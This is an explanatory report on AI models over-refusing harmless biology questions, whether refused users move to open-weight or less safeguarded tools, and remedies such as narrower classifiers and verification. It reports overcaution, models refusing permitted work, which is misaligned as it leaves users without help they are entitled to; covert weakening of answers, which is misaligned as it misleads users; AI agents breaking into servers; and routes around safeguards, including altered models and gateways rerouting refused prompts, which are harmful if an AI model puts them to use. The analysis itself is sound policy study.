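Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. It refused the most in RefusalBench, but Marshall and colleagues found that it refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, and Reflection AI also found a low refusal rate. The prompts differ, and Weidener and colleagues told every model to act as a computational biology assistant. The hosting company's filter might also have blocked their requests. Whatever the cause, a scientist couldn't have predicted from either test alone how Kimi K2.6 would treat a particular question.

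Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model like Beam, so its refusals affect only people who run it as published. Those people would probably include a teacher who switched to Beam after another model refused a harmless question, but would not include a determined malicious user.

### How far open-weight models trail in biology

SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones in general ability. The larger this gap is, the worse the answers harmless users get when they switch to open-weight models, and the less help malicious users get from switching.

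The more detailed estimates come from cybersecurity. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI models' ability to find and fix software flaws, reports that benchmarks place open-weight models about eight months behind, while other evaluators find shorter delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. It warns against treating the lag between release dates as the time a particular person needs to find a substitute. A biologist who already has an account with a hosting company can switch the same afternoon, even if the model there is half a year behind.

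In biology, the available comparisons measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in test scores, not months. *BioStudyBench* (2026) asks models to reproduce findings from biomedical studies published after their training data ends. With the data and analysis tools, four closed models passed 89% of the 25 tasks on average, and four open-weight models passed 70%. Without the data, the averages were 40% and 26%. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3% with the data, against 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of about three tasks. It did better than one of the closed models, GPT-6 Luna, which passed 74.7%. A researcher who switched to an open-weight model after a refusal would notice the drop but could still get a lot of work done.

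Open-weight models can also answer many questions about dangerous pathogens. Reflection AI ran 13 of them on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts worry about. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while expert biologists answering questions in their own fields had a median score below 31%. A malicious user who moved from a closed model to an open-weight one would therefore still have a competent source of help with questions like these.

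Answering such questions is still far from making a weapon. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, although one Kimi user scored 56 points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial was very small and had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model added. Its result is consistent with the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reports that controlled studies found limited evidence of uplift beyond what people could already do with internet access, and mixed evidence for laboratory tasks.

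The review also notes that uplift may depend on what the user already knows. A novice whom Fable 5 refuses may make almost no progress with an open-weight model, while a trained virologist may lose much less by switching, because they can spot bad advice and supply the missing laboratory skill. Reflection AI's trial didn't include anyone with that kind of expertise.

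## How often do refused users move to less safeguarded tools?

No published study appears to have tracked which tools people use after an AI model refuses their science questions. So nobody knows what share of refused users leave, or what share of those who leave choose a less safeguarded tool. The nearest evidence is one documented case of a company switching tools while investigating a break-in. There are also forum posts in which biologists threaten to leave, votes by visitors to a comparison website on tens of thousands of pairs of chatbot answers, and researchers' rough counts of how much people use open-weight models.

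### Hugging Face, July 2026

Pouladian knew about Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model only second-hand, and wondered whether the team's real motive was speed or confidentiality. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the company's own account. A swarm of AI agents had broken into some of Hugging Face's servers over a weekend. OpenAI later said that the agents ran on its own models. To find out what the agents had done, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and malicious code.

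Hugging Face's team first sent this material to leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. AI agents finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face describes keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house as a "second benefit", so confidentiality didn't prompt the switch.

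Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face said they had turned down "a large part of that work", so they had evidently done some of it. Jensen Huang's claim that no closed model would help is stronger than what Hugging Face has reported.

This is a clear case of displacement, because the requests were harmless and the refusals led the team to switch to a model with no outside filter or monitoring. It is much less clear that anyone was worse off. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, argues that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, though the failed first attempt must have taken some time, and it doesn't say that it gave up closed models afterwards. It advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run themselves before an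 incident, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Few biologists are in a similar position. Cisco Talos points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations couldn't have made the same switch at short notice. According to the news site Forkast, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which is far too many to run on an ordinary laptop. A biologist could rent such a model from a hosting company instead, which takes much less expertise. But a biologist whose question is refused is rarely dealing with a break-in, and can more easily wait, rephrase or do without an answer.

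One case also can't show how often refused users switch tools. Other security teams may have run into the same refusals and reworded their requests or read the logs themselves, and they would have had little reason to publish that.

### What biologists say about leaving

The complaints on OpenAI's forum come from the kind of user at issue here, but none describes a completed move to another tool. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the academic whose overnight job stopped was "seriously considering" cancelling a subscription and named no replacement. The virologist in Taiwan wrote that the policy "forces me to switch to other AI services" but didn't name any. In the other thread, csernab only asked whether researchers would need to move to other tools.

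Only one person, a diabetes researcher, named the tool they would switch to. The researcher planned to return to Claude after losing patience with OpenAI's filter, which slowed every reply and occasionally blocked a harmless one. Claude also has safeguards, and Weidener and colleagues found that it refused far more harmless protein-design requests than most of its competitors. The researcher might therefore see more refusals there, depending on the work.

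The American doctoral student stayed with OpenAI despite the filters because the student thought its most expensive plan understood instructions much better than anything else. The student's lab already used Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT side by side, so its members could take a refused question to another model without cancelling a subscription.

People who have stopped using OpenAI's products have little reason to post on its forum, so completed moves could look rarer there than they are. The forum also attracts people who hope to change OpenAI's mind, and threatening to cancel is an obvious way to try, so threats could look more common than they are.

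### Votes between two answers

A larger sample comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single question with no follow-up. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand to train a small model, which then sorted all the replies with about 88% accuracy.

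Pasch separates refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability or the information. For example, a model makes a technical refusal when it can't give today's gold price because it has no internet access. Pasch counts replies that express a reservation but still attempt the task separately, as disclaimers.

| Type of reply | Replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
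|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for factors including which models were competing and how long their replies were. The 37-point estimate is larger than the raw gap of 28 points between normal answers and ethical refusals, probably because two models often refuse the same prompt, so neither is compared with a real answer. These shared refusals would also explain why so many votes on refusals were ties.

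About 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds had not triggered OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Many were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the votes on these unflagged prompts, slightly less than the 11% they won on flagged ones. Refusals of unflagged prompts are the closest thing in the data to over-refusal, but Pasch doesn't report results for science questions.

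Voting against a refusal is still very different from leaving a service. The voter already has a free second answer on the screen, while a refused user has to open another service, perhaps pay for it, and explain the problem again. The winning model may have safeguards just as strict as the losing one's. Each vote also covers only one prompt. Someone who asks 100 questions a month and has two refused might vote against the model both times but keep the subscription because of the other 98.

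Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, try to estimate market shares from votes by fitting a discrete choice model to LMArena data. Researchers who use such a model assume that people pick the option they value most, and estimate from many choices how much people care about each feature, such as the quality of an answer or the risk of a refusal. They can then predict what people would choose under untested conditions.

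Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source ones, but refuse more often. These refusals let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed model wins 75% of votes against an open one when both answer. On risky prompts, the closed model refuses 40% of the time, while the open model answers everything and wins whenever the closed one refuses. The closed model then wins only 45% of votes on risky prompts (0.6 × 75%), and the open model wins 55% despite being worse. If a regulator made both models refuse the same prompts, the closed model would again win 75% of votes on the prompts both answered. Kireyev and Vitorino therefore predict that uniform moderation rules could concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models.

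This study is the best available support for the displacement argument because it connects refusals to the choice between closed and open models. But the London School of Economics' repository holds only an abstract, which gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The study also predicts market shares from votes instead of tracking whether people change tools. And its "risky prompts" differ from harmless biology questions, although some biology questions probably fall into that category.

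In the experiment with imaginary motives, Zheng and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they were to keep using the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.49 after a full answer, 2.98 points lower after a flat refusal and 1.21 points lower after a partial answer. People who have just seen a prepared refusal to a question they didn't need answered may well overstate how they would react in real life. Participants also rated only whether they would stay, and were not asked where they would go instead.

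### People with several accounts

Many refused users could probably switch to another AI chat service they already use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which services they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the past six months, and more than half had used three or more. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, so the figures for the general public are probably lower.

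When these people were asked about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, 15.3% of those who answered named censorship, which included mistaken refusals and blocked creative writing. Only invented facts came up more often. Grok users were the only group to rate content policy as their most important reason for choosing a service, though only 26 of them gave ratings. A biologist who switched to Grok might not get an unguarded tool, since Weidener and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request they tried.

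Awan and colleagues asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, and 20.3% of ChatGPT subscribers said they would switch to a competitor. They didn't ask what users would do after a refusal, and only 18 of the 171 people who gave their occupation were researchers or academics. Asking a few hundred biologists what they would do after a refusal would be a cheap first step, although their answers would also be intentions.

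A smaller study, *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looked at why people switch between AI models from day to day. Ten people who regularly used at least two models kept a diary for four days and then gave interviews. They used different models for different stages of a task, chose faster or cheaper models for easy work, and checked one model's facts against another's. Refusals aren't among the reported reasons for switching. Six of the ten were graduate students in computing, engineering and design, so they would seldom have triggered a biology filter.

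Awan and colleagues say switching takes negligible effort because a user can open another browser tab, but four of the ten participants in the diary study stayed with a familiar model at least some of the time because explaining their background to another one was too much trouble. Pyo and colleagues quote a wildlife photographer who thought it would take a whole day to give Claude the background Gemini already had on the photographer's interest in birds. A biologist with a long project history in one chatbot might feel the same and take only the refused question elsewhere. Such partial moves are probably more common than cancelling, and subscription figures would not show them.

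### Downloads and market shares

Statistics on open-weight models are easier to find than statistics on refused users. The numbers are large, but they don't show how many refused users switched tools. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to refuse less, and another 8,164 repackaged copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 such models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total.

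Very few of these downloads can be related to biologists being refused. The list in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes GPT-J, an early text generator that was never trained to refuse, so people who downloaded it weren't necessarily avoiding refusals. The tenth most downloaded model on the list had more than 2.5 million downloads, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total. One person or automated system can also download the same model many times.

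10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly altered models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase began when a new tool made alteration much easier, so it reflects easier production and is weak evidence of demand. The count also ends in March 2026, three months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications built on altered models. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. The rest included erotic role-play and help with programming. Science wasn't one of the categories, though a biologist could ask a general chatbot science questions. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as openly malicious, and the users of those applications are unlikely to be harmless people driven away by a mistaken refusal.

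Usage figures are more informative than download counts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the text there. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $0.23 for open models. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance.

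A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a setting, and the open models were about eight times cheaper, yet about four-fifths of the traffic stayed with closed models. Refusals can't have pushed more than the remaining fifth to open-weight models. Price alone could explain much of that fifth, and so could privacy, which Hugging Face valued even though it switched for another reason. These figures also predate Fable 5, and they combine all subjects, so a large shift among biologists would barely change them.

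### Why the data are scarce

A provider can see that a refused user stopped writing, but not what the user did next. *RAW*, the study of refusals in chatbot logs, has this limitation, and so does research on shopping. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines 67 conversations in which people asked a chatbot what to buy. In 49, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards, and none of the other 18 ended with a clear report of a purchase or a decision not to buy. The paper warns against treating this as a measured purchase rate of zero. Similarly, a provider can't conclude that refused users don't go elsewhere just because it never hears of them doing so.

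When a refused user moves to another service, that service has no record of the earlier refusal. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees what they ask it. Providers also have little commercial reason to publish how many customers their filters drive away.

A few organisations can see both a refused request and a second attempt on another model. A marketplace like OpenRouter handles both if the developer makes them there. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams install a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends those prompts to a less restricted model under the team's own control. A laboratory with a gateway like this would have an exact record of the refused requests that went to the other model. Nobody appears to have published such records, and they would cover only people technical enough to build the system, not students or teachers.

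### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could measure how often refused users move to less safeguarded tools by following users instead of companies. They could recruit students, teachers, independent learners and scientists, with and without trusted access, and ask them to share their conversation histories from every AI service they use. A program on each participant's computer could pick out the biology questions, mark which ones a model refused or passed to a fallback, and discard everything else. Participants would have to report their use of locally run models themselves.

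The simplest measure is what happens in the hour after a refusal. Some people would have asked a second model anyway, as the diary study shows, so the researchers would need to subtract the rate after normal answers:

share who leave because of a refusal = share who try another tool after a refusal − share who try another tool after an answer

If participants tried another tool after 30% of refusals and 12% of answers (both invented figures), the difference would be 18 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 participants could be large enough. If each asked 20 biology questions a month and had 5% of them refused, the study would record 1,000 refusals a month. If 200 of those refusals led to a move to another tool, the study could estimate the share of moves that went to a less safeguarded tool to within about seven percentage points.

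The researchers would also have to keep testing the safeguards of each tool users moved to, because the refusal rates of GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed noticeably within a few months in 2026. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for more than 400 social issues and can detect policy changes that companies haven't announced. A version for biology could use the openly harmful prompts from RefusalBench.

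People who are refused often may differ from people who are rarely refused in ways that also affect which tools they use. Sudden changes in filtering help researchers get around this problem, and Fable 5 offers two examples. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, then loosened the filter on 6 August. Researchers could compare biologists with mathematicians, whose questions the filter did not block in the June test. Suppose that, after the August update, the share of questions that biologists sent to less safeguarded tools fell from 12% to 7%, while the mathematicians' share fell from 6% to 5%. The mathematicians' one-point drop would reflect everything else that changed that month, such as new models and lower prices. Subtracting it from the biologists' five-point drop would leave four points as the estimated effect of loosening the filter.

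The launch of Fable 5 is a weaker test of whether refusals drive users away than it appears. Biologists using the Claude app had Opus 4.8 before 9 June, and the filter sent their questions to Opus 4.8 afterwards, so they missed an improvement but lost nothing they already had. The US government then took Fable 5 offline after three days (Towards AI, *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*). This affected mathematicians more, because Fable 5 had answered their questions but mostly not those of biologists. If mathematicians then looked for other tools, comparing the two groups would understate how many biologists the filter had driven away. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 that month, which gave everyone a better open-weight model to move to.

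The August update avoids most of these problems. Fable 5 was back by mid-July for at least some customers, since Hugging Face tried to use it then. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so researchers would have less than four weeks of data from the retrained filter on the original model. The update mainly helped learners, and most schools and universities in the northern hemisphere were on holiday then. Researchers would therefore do better to recruit students in countries such as Brazil and Australia, where August falls in term time. Virologists could be a second comparison group, because the update did little for them. If students came back to Claude in August and virologists didn't, the retrained filter would be the most likely reason.

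Researchers could attempt this study now with people who haven't deleted their conversation histories from that period. The next time a provider loosens a filter, it could get a clearer result by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest. It could then see whether users still on the old filter asked fewer biology questions, and volunteers from both halves could share where else they had asked such questions.

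## Should providers refuse less, or shift the cost in other ways?

Anthropic had to decide how many biology requests Fable 5 would block without knowing how many people the filter would drive away. Every provider with a strong model faces the same choice. It can refuse fewer requests and accept some extra risk of misuse, or keep refusing and look for ways to reduce the burden on people who pose no risk.

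### The case for broad blocking

The best argument for Anthropic's launch filter is that it left hardly anyone worse off than if the company had delayed the model for the weeks or months needed to build a more precise filter. Programmers and mathematicians got the new model at once, and biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, which they would also have been using during a delay.

A dangerous answer can also do more harm than a mistaken refusal. A biologist who is wrongly refused can try again when the filter improves, but nobody can take back an answer that helped start an epidemic. Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It also cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

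The comparison with a delay justifies a broad filter only for as long as Anthropic needs to build a better one, so it gets weaker over time. In December, nearly six months after the launch, a virologist who pays for Fable 5.2 still gets many answers from Opus. The realistic alternative to the broad filter is now a more precise one, or a way for the virologist to prove who they are.

### The case against

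Most critics accept that biological weapons are a serious danger but object to who bears the burden of protecting against them. Almost everyone the filter blocks posed no risk, and those with the least money and the weakest institutions have the fewest ways around it.

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, written by a researcher working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease found mainly in West Africa, supports biosecurity measures but warns that their effects may be uneven across the world. A filter that blocks work on dangerous pathogens will tend to affect research most in the countries where those pathogens circulate, because more of the local research is about them. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* includes a similar complaint from an academic on behalf of scientists in Brazil.

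Refusals could also lead to deaths by slowing work on a vaccine or a diagnosis, and those deaths wouldn't appear in any report on misuse. At launch, Fable 5 refused nearly all the rare disease cases that Okonkwo and colleagues tried. It is therefore unfair to weigh a catastrophe from misuse against mere annoyance from refusals. But nobody appears to have documented a treatment delayed by a refusal, and fallback models probably prevent much of this harm.

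### A break-even rule

The two sides are partly arguing about quantities, and a simple rule shows which ones matter. Blocking a group of requests pays when

p(1 − d)H > (1 − p)c

where:

- p is the share of blocked requests that are malicious
- H is the expected harm averted by blocking one malicious request
- d is the share of malicious users who would get equal help elsewhere
- c is the cost of refusing one harmless request

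The left side is the average benefit of a block and the right side is its average cost. Because p is tiny, the break-even point is very close to p = c / ((1 − d)H). Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken refusal costs $5 and that blocking a malicious request averts $1,000,000 of expected harm. If no malicious user could get equal help elsewhere, blocking is worthwhile when more than about one blocked request in 200,000 is malicious. If 90% of malicious users could get equal help elsewhere, the threshold rises to one in 20,000.

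The rule so far treats a $5 loss the same whoever bears it. A provider might reasonably give more weight to a pupil without a good teacher than to a professor with three other subscriptions. Suppose a third of the harmless refusals fall on disadvantaged users, and the provider gives their losses triple weight. The average cost then rises from $5 to $8.33, and blocking is worthwhile only if a higher share of requests is malicious. The table also shows the results if a good fallback cuts the cost to 50 cents, or if a refusal holds up a research project and costs $500.

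| Cost of a mistaken refusal (invented) | Threshold if d = 0 | Threshold if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $8.33, with triple weight for a third of users | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| $0.50, with a good fallback | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| $500, for a delayed research project | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

Displacement affects two terms in the rule, d and c. When malicious users can get equal help elsewhere, d rises and the benefit of blocking shrinks, however large H is. When harmless users go elsewhere, d stays the same, but c can rise or fall. A student who finds an equally good answer within a minute loses less than $5, while one who gets a wrong answer from a weak model may lose more.

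The two kinds of displacement needn't rise together, because a pupil may not bother to try a second model but someone planning an attack has a strong reason to. We would therefore learn little about d even from a perfect study of where biologists go after a refusal. The rule also assumes that refusing a malicious user makes no difference if they get equal help elsewhere. If the first provider would probably have caught that person, driving them away does net harm.

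Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 offers capabilities found nowhere else implies that d is close to zero for the model's most advanced help. That may well have been true in June, but d rises as open-weight models catch up. For textbook biology, d was close to 1 from the start.

A provider should therefore apply the rule to each kind of request separately. Suppose a filter blocks a million requests, ten of which are malicious. That is one in 100,000, so blocking them all seems worthwhile if d is zero. But if all ten are among 100,000 dual-use requests and the other 900,000 are elementary questions, blocking the dual-use requests would be worthwhile even with d at 0.9, while blocking the elementary questions would cost $4.5 million and prevent no harm.

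Anthropic would reply that it blocks a margin of apparently harmless requests because classifiers make mistakes. In this example, the margin is worthwhile only if it stops at least five equally dangerous requests among the 900,000.

### How large the harm might be

Nobody has published a value for p, and H is very uncertain. A provider with an estimate of the total harm would need neither, because it could compare that estimate directly with the total cost of mistaken refusals.

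Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skills by the share who would try, the chance that the attack takes off and the likely number of deaths. Righetti supposes that AI lets another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In this scenario, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

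If each mistaken refusal costs $5, then $100 billion in harm a year equals the cost of 20 billion mistaken refusals. If safeguards averted only a tenth of that harm, the savings would still equal the cost of 2 billion. The hypothetical provider that refuses 50,000 harmless biology requests a month would impose costs of only $3 million a year.

These totals are uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The median estimates from eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, imply about 6,000 extra deaths instead of 12,000. Righetti also assumes no further precautions and excludes state programmes, which need a separate analysis.

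A larger survey had similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if companies guarded their models against attempts to evade safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

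That drop of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. But the experts were told to imagine that the most advanced models all had closed weights, which is close to assuming a low d. With competent open-weight models already available, the same safeguards would probably achieve less.

Trials have produced mixed evidence on how much AI helps people. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Laboratory work is harder than planning, and in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a laboratory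 trial. That trial took place in mid-2025, so it can't show how much Fable 5 would help.

Even the lower estimates support blocking requests when the answer would give rare and serious help. But refusing a question about giraffes prevents no harm, however bad an epidemic would be.

### Comparing the remedies

Providers have several ways to reduce the cost of refusals or move it to someone better able to bear it.

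| Remedy | Who gains most | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower classifiers | Learners and patients | Dangerous requests near the boundary get through |
| Partial answers | Anyone with a question near the boundary | Attackers combine several partial answers |
| Announced fallbacks | Learners who can't judge an answer themselves | Attackers learn what triggers the filter |
| Verification of individuals | Scientists whose institution hasn't signed up | Impostors and malicious experts pass |
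| Appeals | Professionals who repeat the same kind of work | Attackers use appeals to test the boundary |
| Access through schools and libraries | Pupils, teachers and independent learners | Shared accounts hide who is asking |
| Filtered training data in open-weight models | The public | The model lacks useful knowledge, and skilled users can restore what is dangerous |

### Narrower classifiers

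A better classifier can reduce mistaken refusals without making attacks easier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The replacement refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic found that it was harder to evade.

Much of the improvement comes from a two-stage design like the one on Opus 5. The first stage can be oversensitive without bothering users, because it never refuses anything itself. The second stage compares the answer with the request, which helps it catch tricks such as calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

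However, the 0.05% is an average over all subjects, and Sonnet 4.5 had a much narrower filter than Fable 5. A company's choice of what to block can matter more than how accurately its classifier detects it. This is also true in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1, partly because it had decided to let the model look for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them.

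*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more careful way to draw the line, also from cybersecurity. It rates each request on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Several of these correspond to terms in the break-even rule. A request that legitimate users make very often has a low p, and one that is valuable to defenders has a high c. A biology filter could use similar ratings, all of which would favour answering the giraffe question.

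A perfectly accurate classifier would still block researchers' dual-use requests, so improving accuracy mainly helps learners and patients, as Anthropic intended with the August 2026 update.

### Partial answers

A model can also give the harmless part of an answer and withhold the rest. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with a method called safe-completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. During training, each answer gets separate scores between 0 and 1 for safety and helpfulness, and the model's reward is their product. A dangerous answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. A safe but useless refusal also scores badly, so the model learns to offer general information or a safer alternative.

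Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the version trained on safe-completions was as safe as the one trained to refuse. Its safe answers scored about half a point higher on a 1-to-4 helpfulness scale.

People compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's.

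These results are encouraging, but students may gain less than you'd expect from the scores. A flat refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, and safety advice that doesn't answer the question scores 2. Part of the half-point increase could therefore come from more informative refusals. Yuan and colleagues also didn't test whether anybody learned more.

Partial answers seem to be common already. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models gave hedged but useful help on dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals would miss. When a model gives a learner a partial answer, it should say that it has left something out. The partial answers in the 480-person experiment didn't do this.

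Partial answers can't help when an outer filter stops the request first. An attacker might also collect harmless-looking pieces over several conversations, so a provider that gives partial answers still needs to look for patterns across each account's conversations.

### Announced fallbacks

It takes a provider almost no effort to tell users that a weaker model has answered, and learners who see the notice know to check the answer. Anthropic has always announced its biology fallbacks on Fable 5, but for AI research it tried weakening answers without telling users. Goldman reported this in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing the model's safety report. The policy applied to some requests about building advanced AI models, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

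Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually support Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and promised to make the restriction visible.

The affair shows that hidden limits can damage trust even when they affect very few requests, because anyone who knew about the policy had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. A biology student would be worse off than an AI researcher, being less likely to notice a poor answer.

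Visibility also has drawbacks. A notice lets attackers test which wording gets through, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new classifiers. For biology, visibility seems worth these drawbacks because an attacker can often tell that an answer is weak, while many learners can't.

Providers could also stop charging for biology requests that their classifiers block. That would move a small part of the burden from the refused user to the company that chose the filter, although Anthropic would lose one of its defences against coordinated attacks.

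### Verification of individuals

Verification could help the scientists whom neither a narrower filter nor a partial answer would satisfy, if providers opened trusted access to individuals.

BioTIER suggests how much a provider could safely unlock. SecureBio says that 249 of the BioTIER prompts involve information so dangerous that a model should refuse everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should withhold from the public but share with verified researchers. By this standard, verified researchers should get answers to over a third of the prompts that a public model should refuse.

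As a made-up example, if each refusal costs a virologist $5 and she gets 20 a month, she loses $1,200 a year, far more than the price of a $50 identity check. The risk of approving the wrong person matters more than that price, and it is a reason to unlock only some dual-use content for individuals.

Biosecurity organisations already recommend matching access to risk. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) advises developers to set controls according to how dangerous a tool is, and asks the platforms that host such tools to maintain equity and access. A RAND report makes a similar proposal for biological data. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, says in Owens's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that the datasets most open to misuse should go to legitimate scientists. Owens notes that restricting public data could slow research.

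None of these proposals includes results from a programme for individuals. A provider could start with a few hundred virologists who don't belong to a participating institution, then publish how many it approved, how long they waited and whether any misused their access.

### Appeals, schools and libraries

Refused users could also ask a person to review the decision. No provider appears to have published results from an appeals process for science questions. If a review costs $20 and a refusal costs $5, the review isn't worth doing to correct a single refusal. But if the reviewer's decision also corrects the filter, and 1,000 pupils would have asked the same question about giraffes, the appeal saves $5,000.

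Appeals would suit a laboratory that runs the same analysis every week, but a sixteen-year-old revising for tomorrow's exam can't wait for a decision and may not know that the refusal was a mistake. A provider that relied only on appeals would so hear mostly from confident professionals. It could correct this bias by also reviewing a random sample of blocked elementary questions.

Pupils and independent learners might do better with access through a school or public library. The institution would vouch for its users, and the provider would remove the safety margin for them while still blocking dual-use work. The risk would be small if this access opened only textbook material. The retired electrician could use a library account without needing a passport check or a published paper.

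This idea is also untested, and few schools or libraries could meet OpenAI's current terms. A shared account would make it hard to tell one user's questions from another's, and a library might not want to record what its readers ask. But if textbook questions are safe enough for every library, it would be simpler for the provider to stop blocking them for everyone.

### Filtering training data

Changes to closed models can't stop a malicious user who switches to an open-weight one. Developers can try to make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, so the models never learn it. This would lower d and make the safeguards on closed models more useful.

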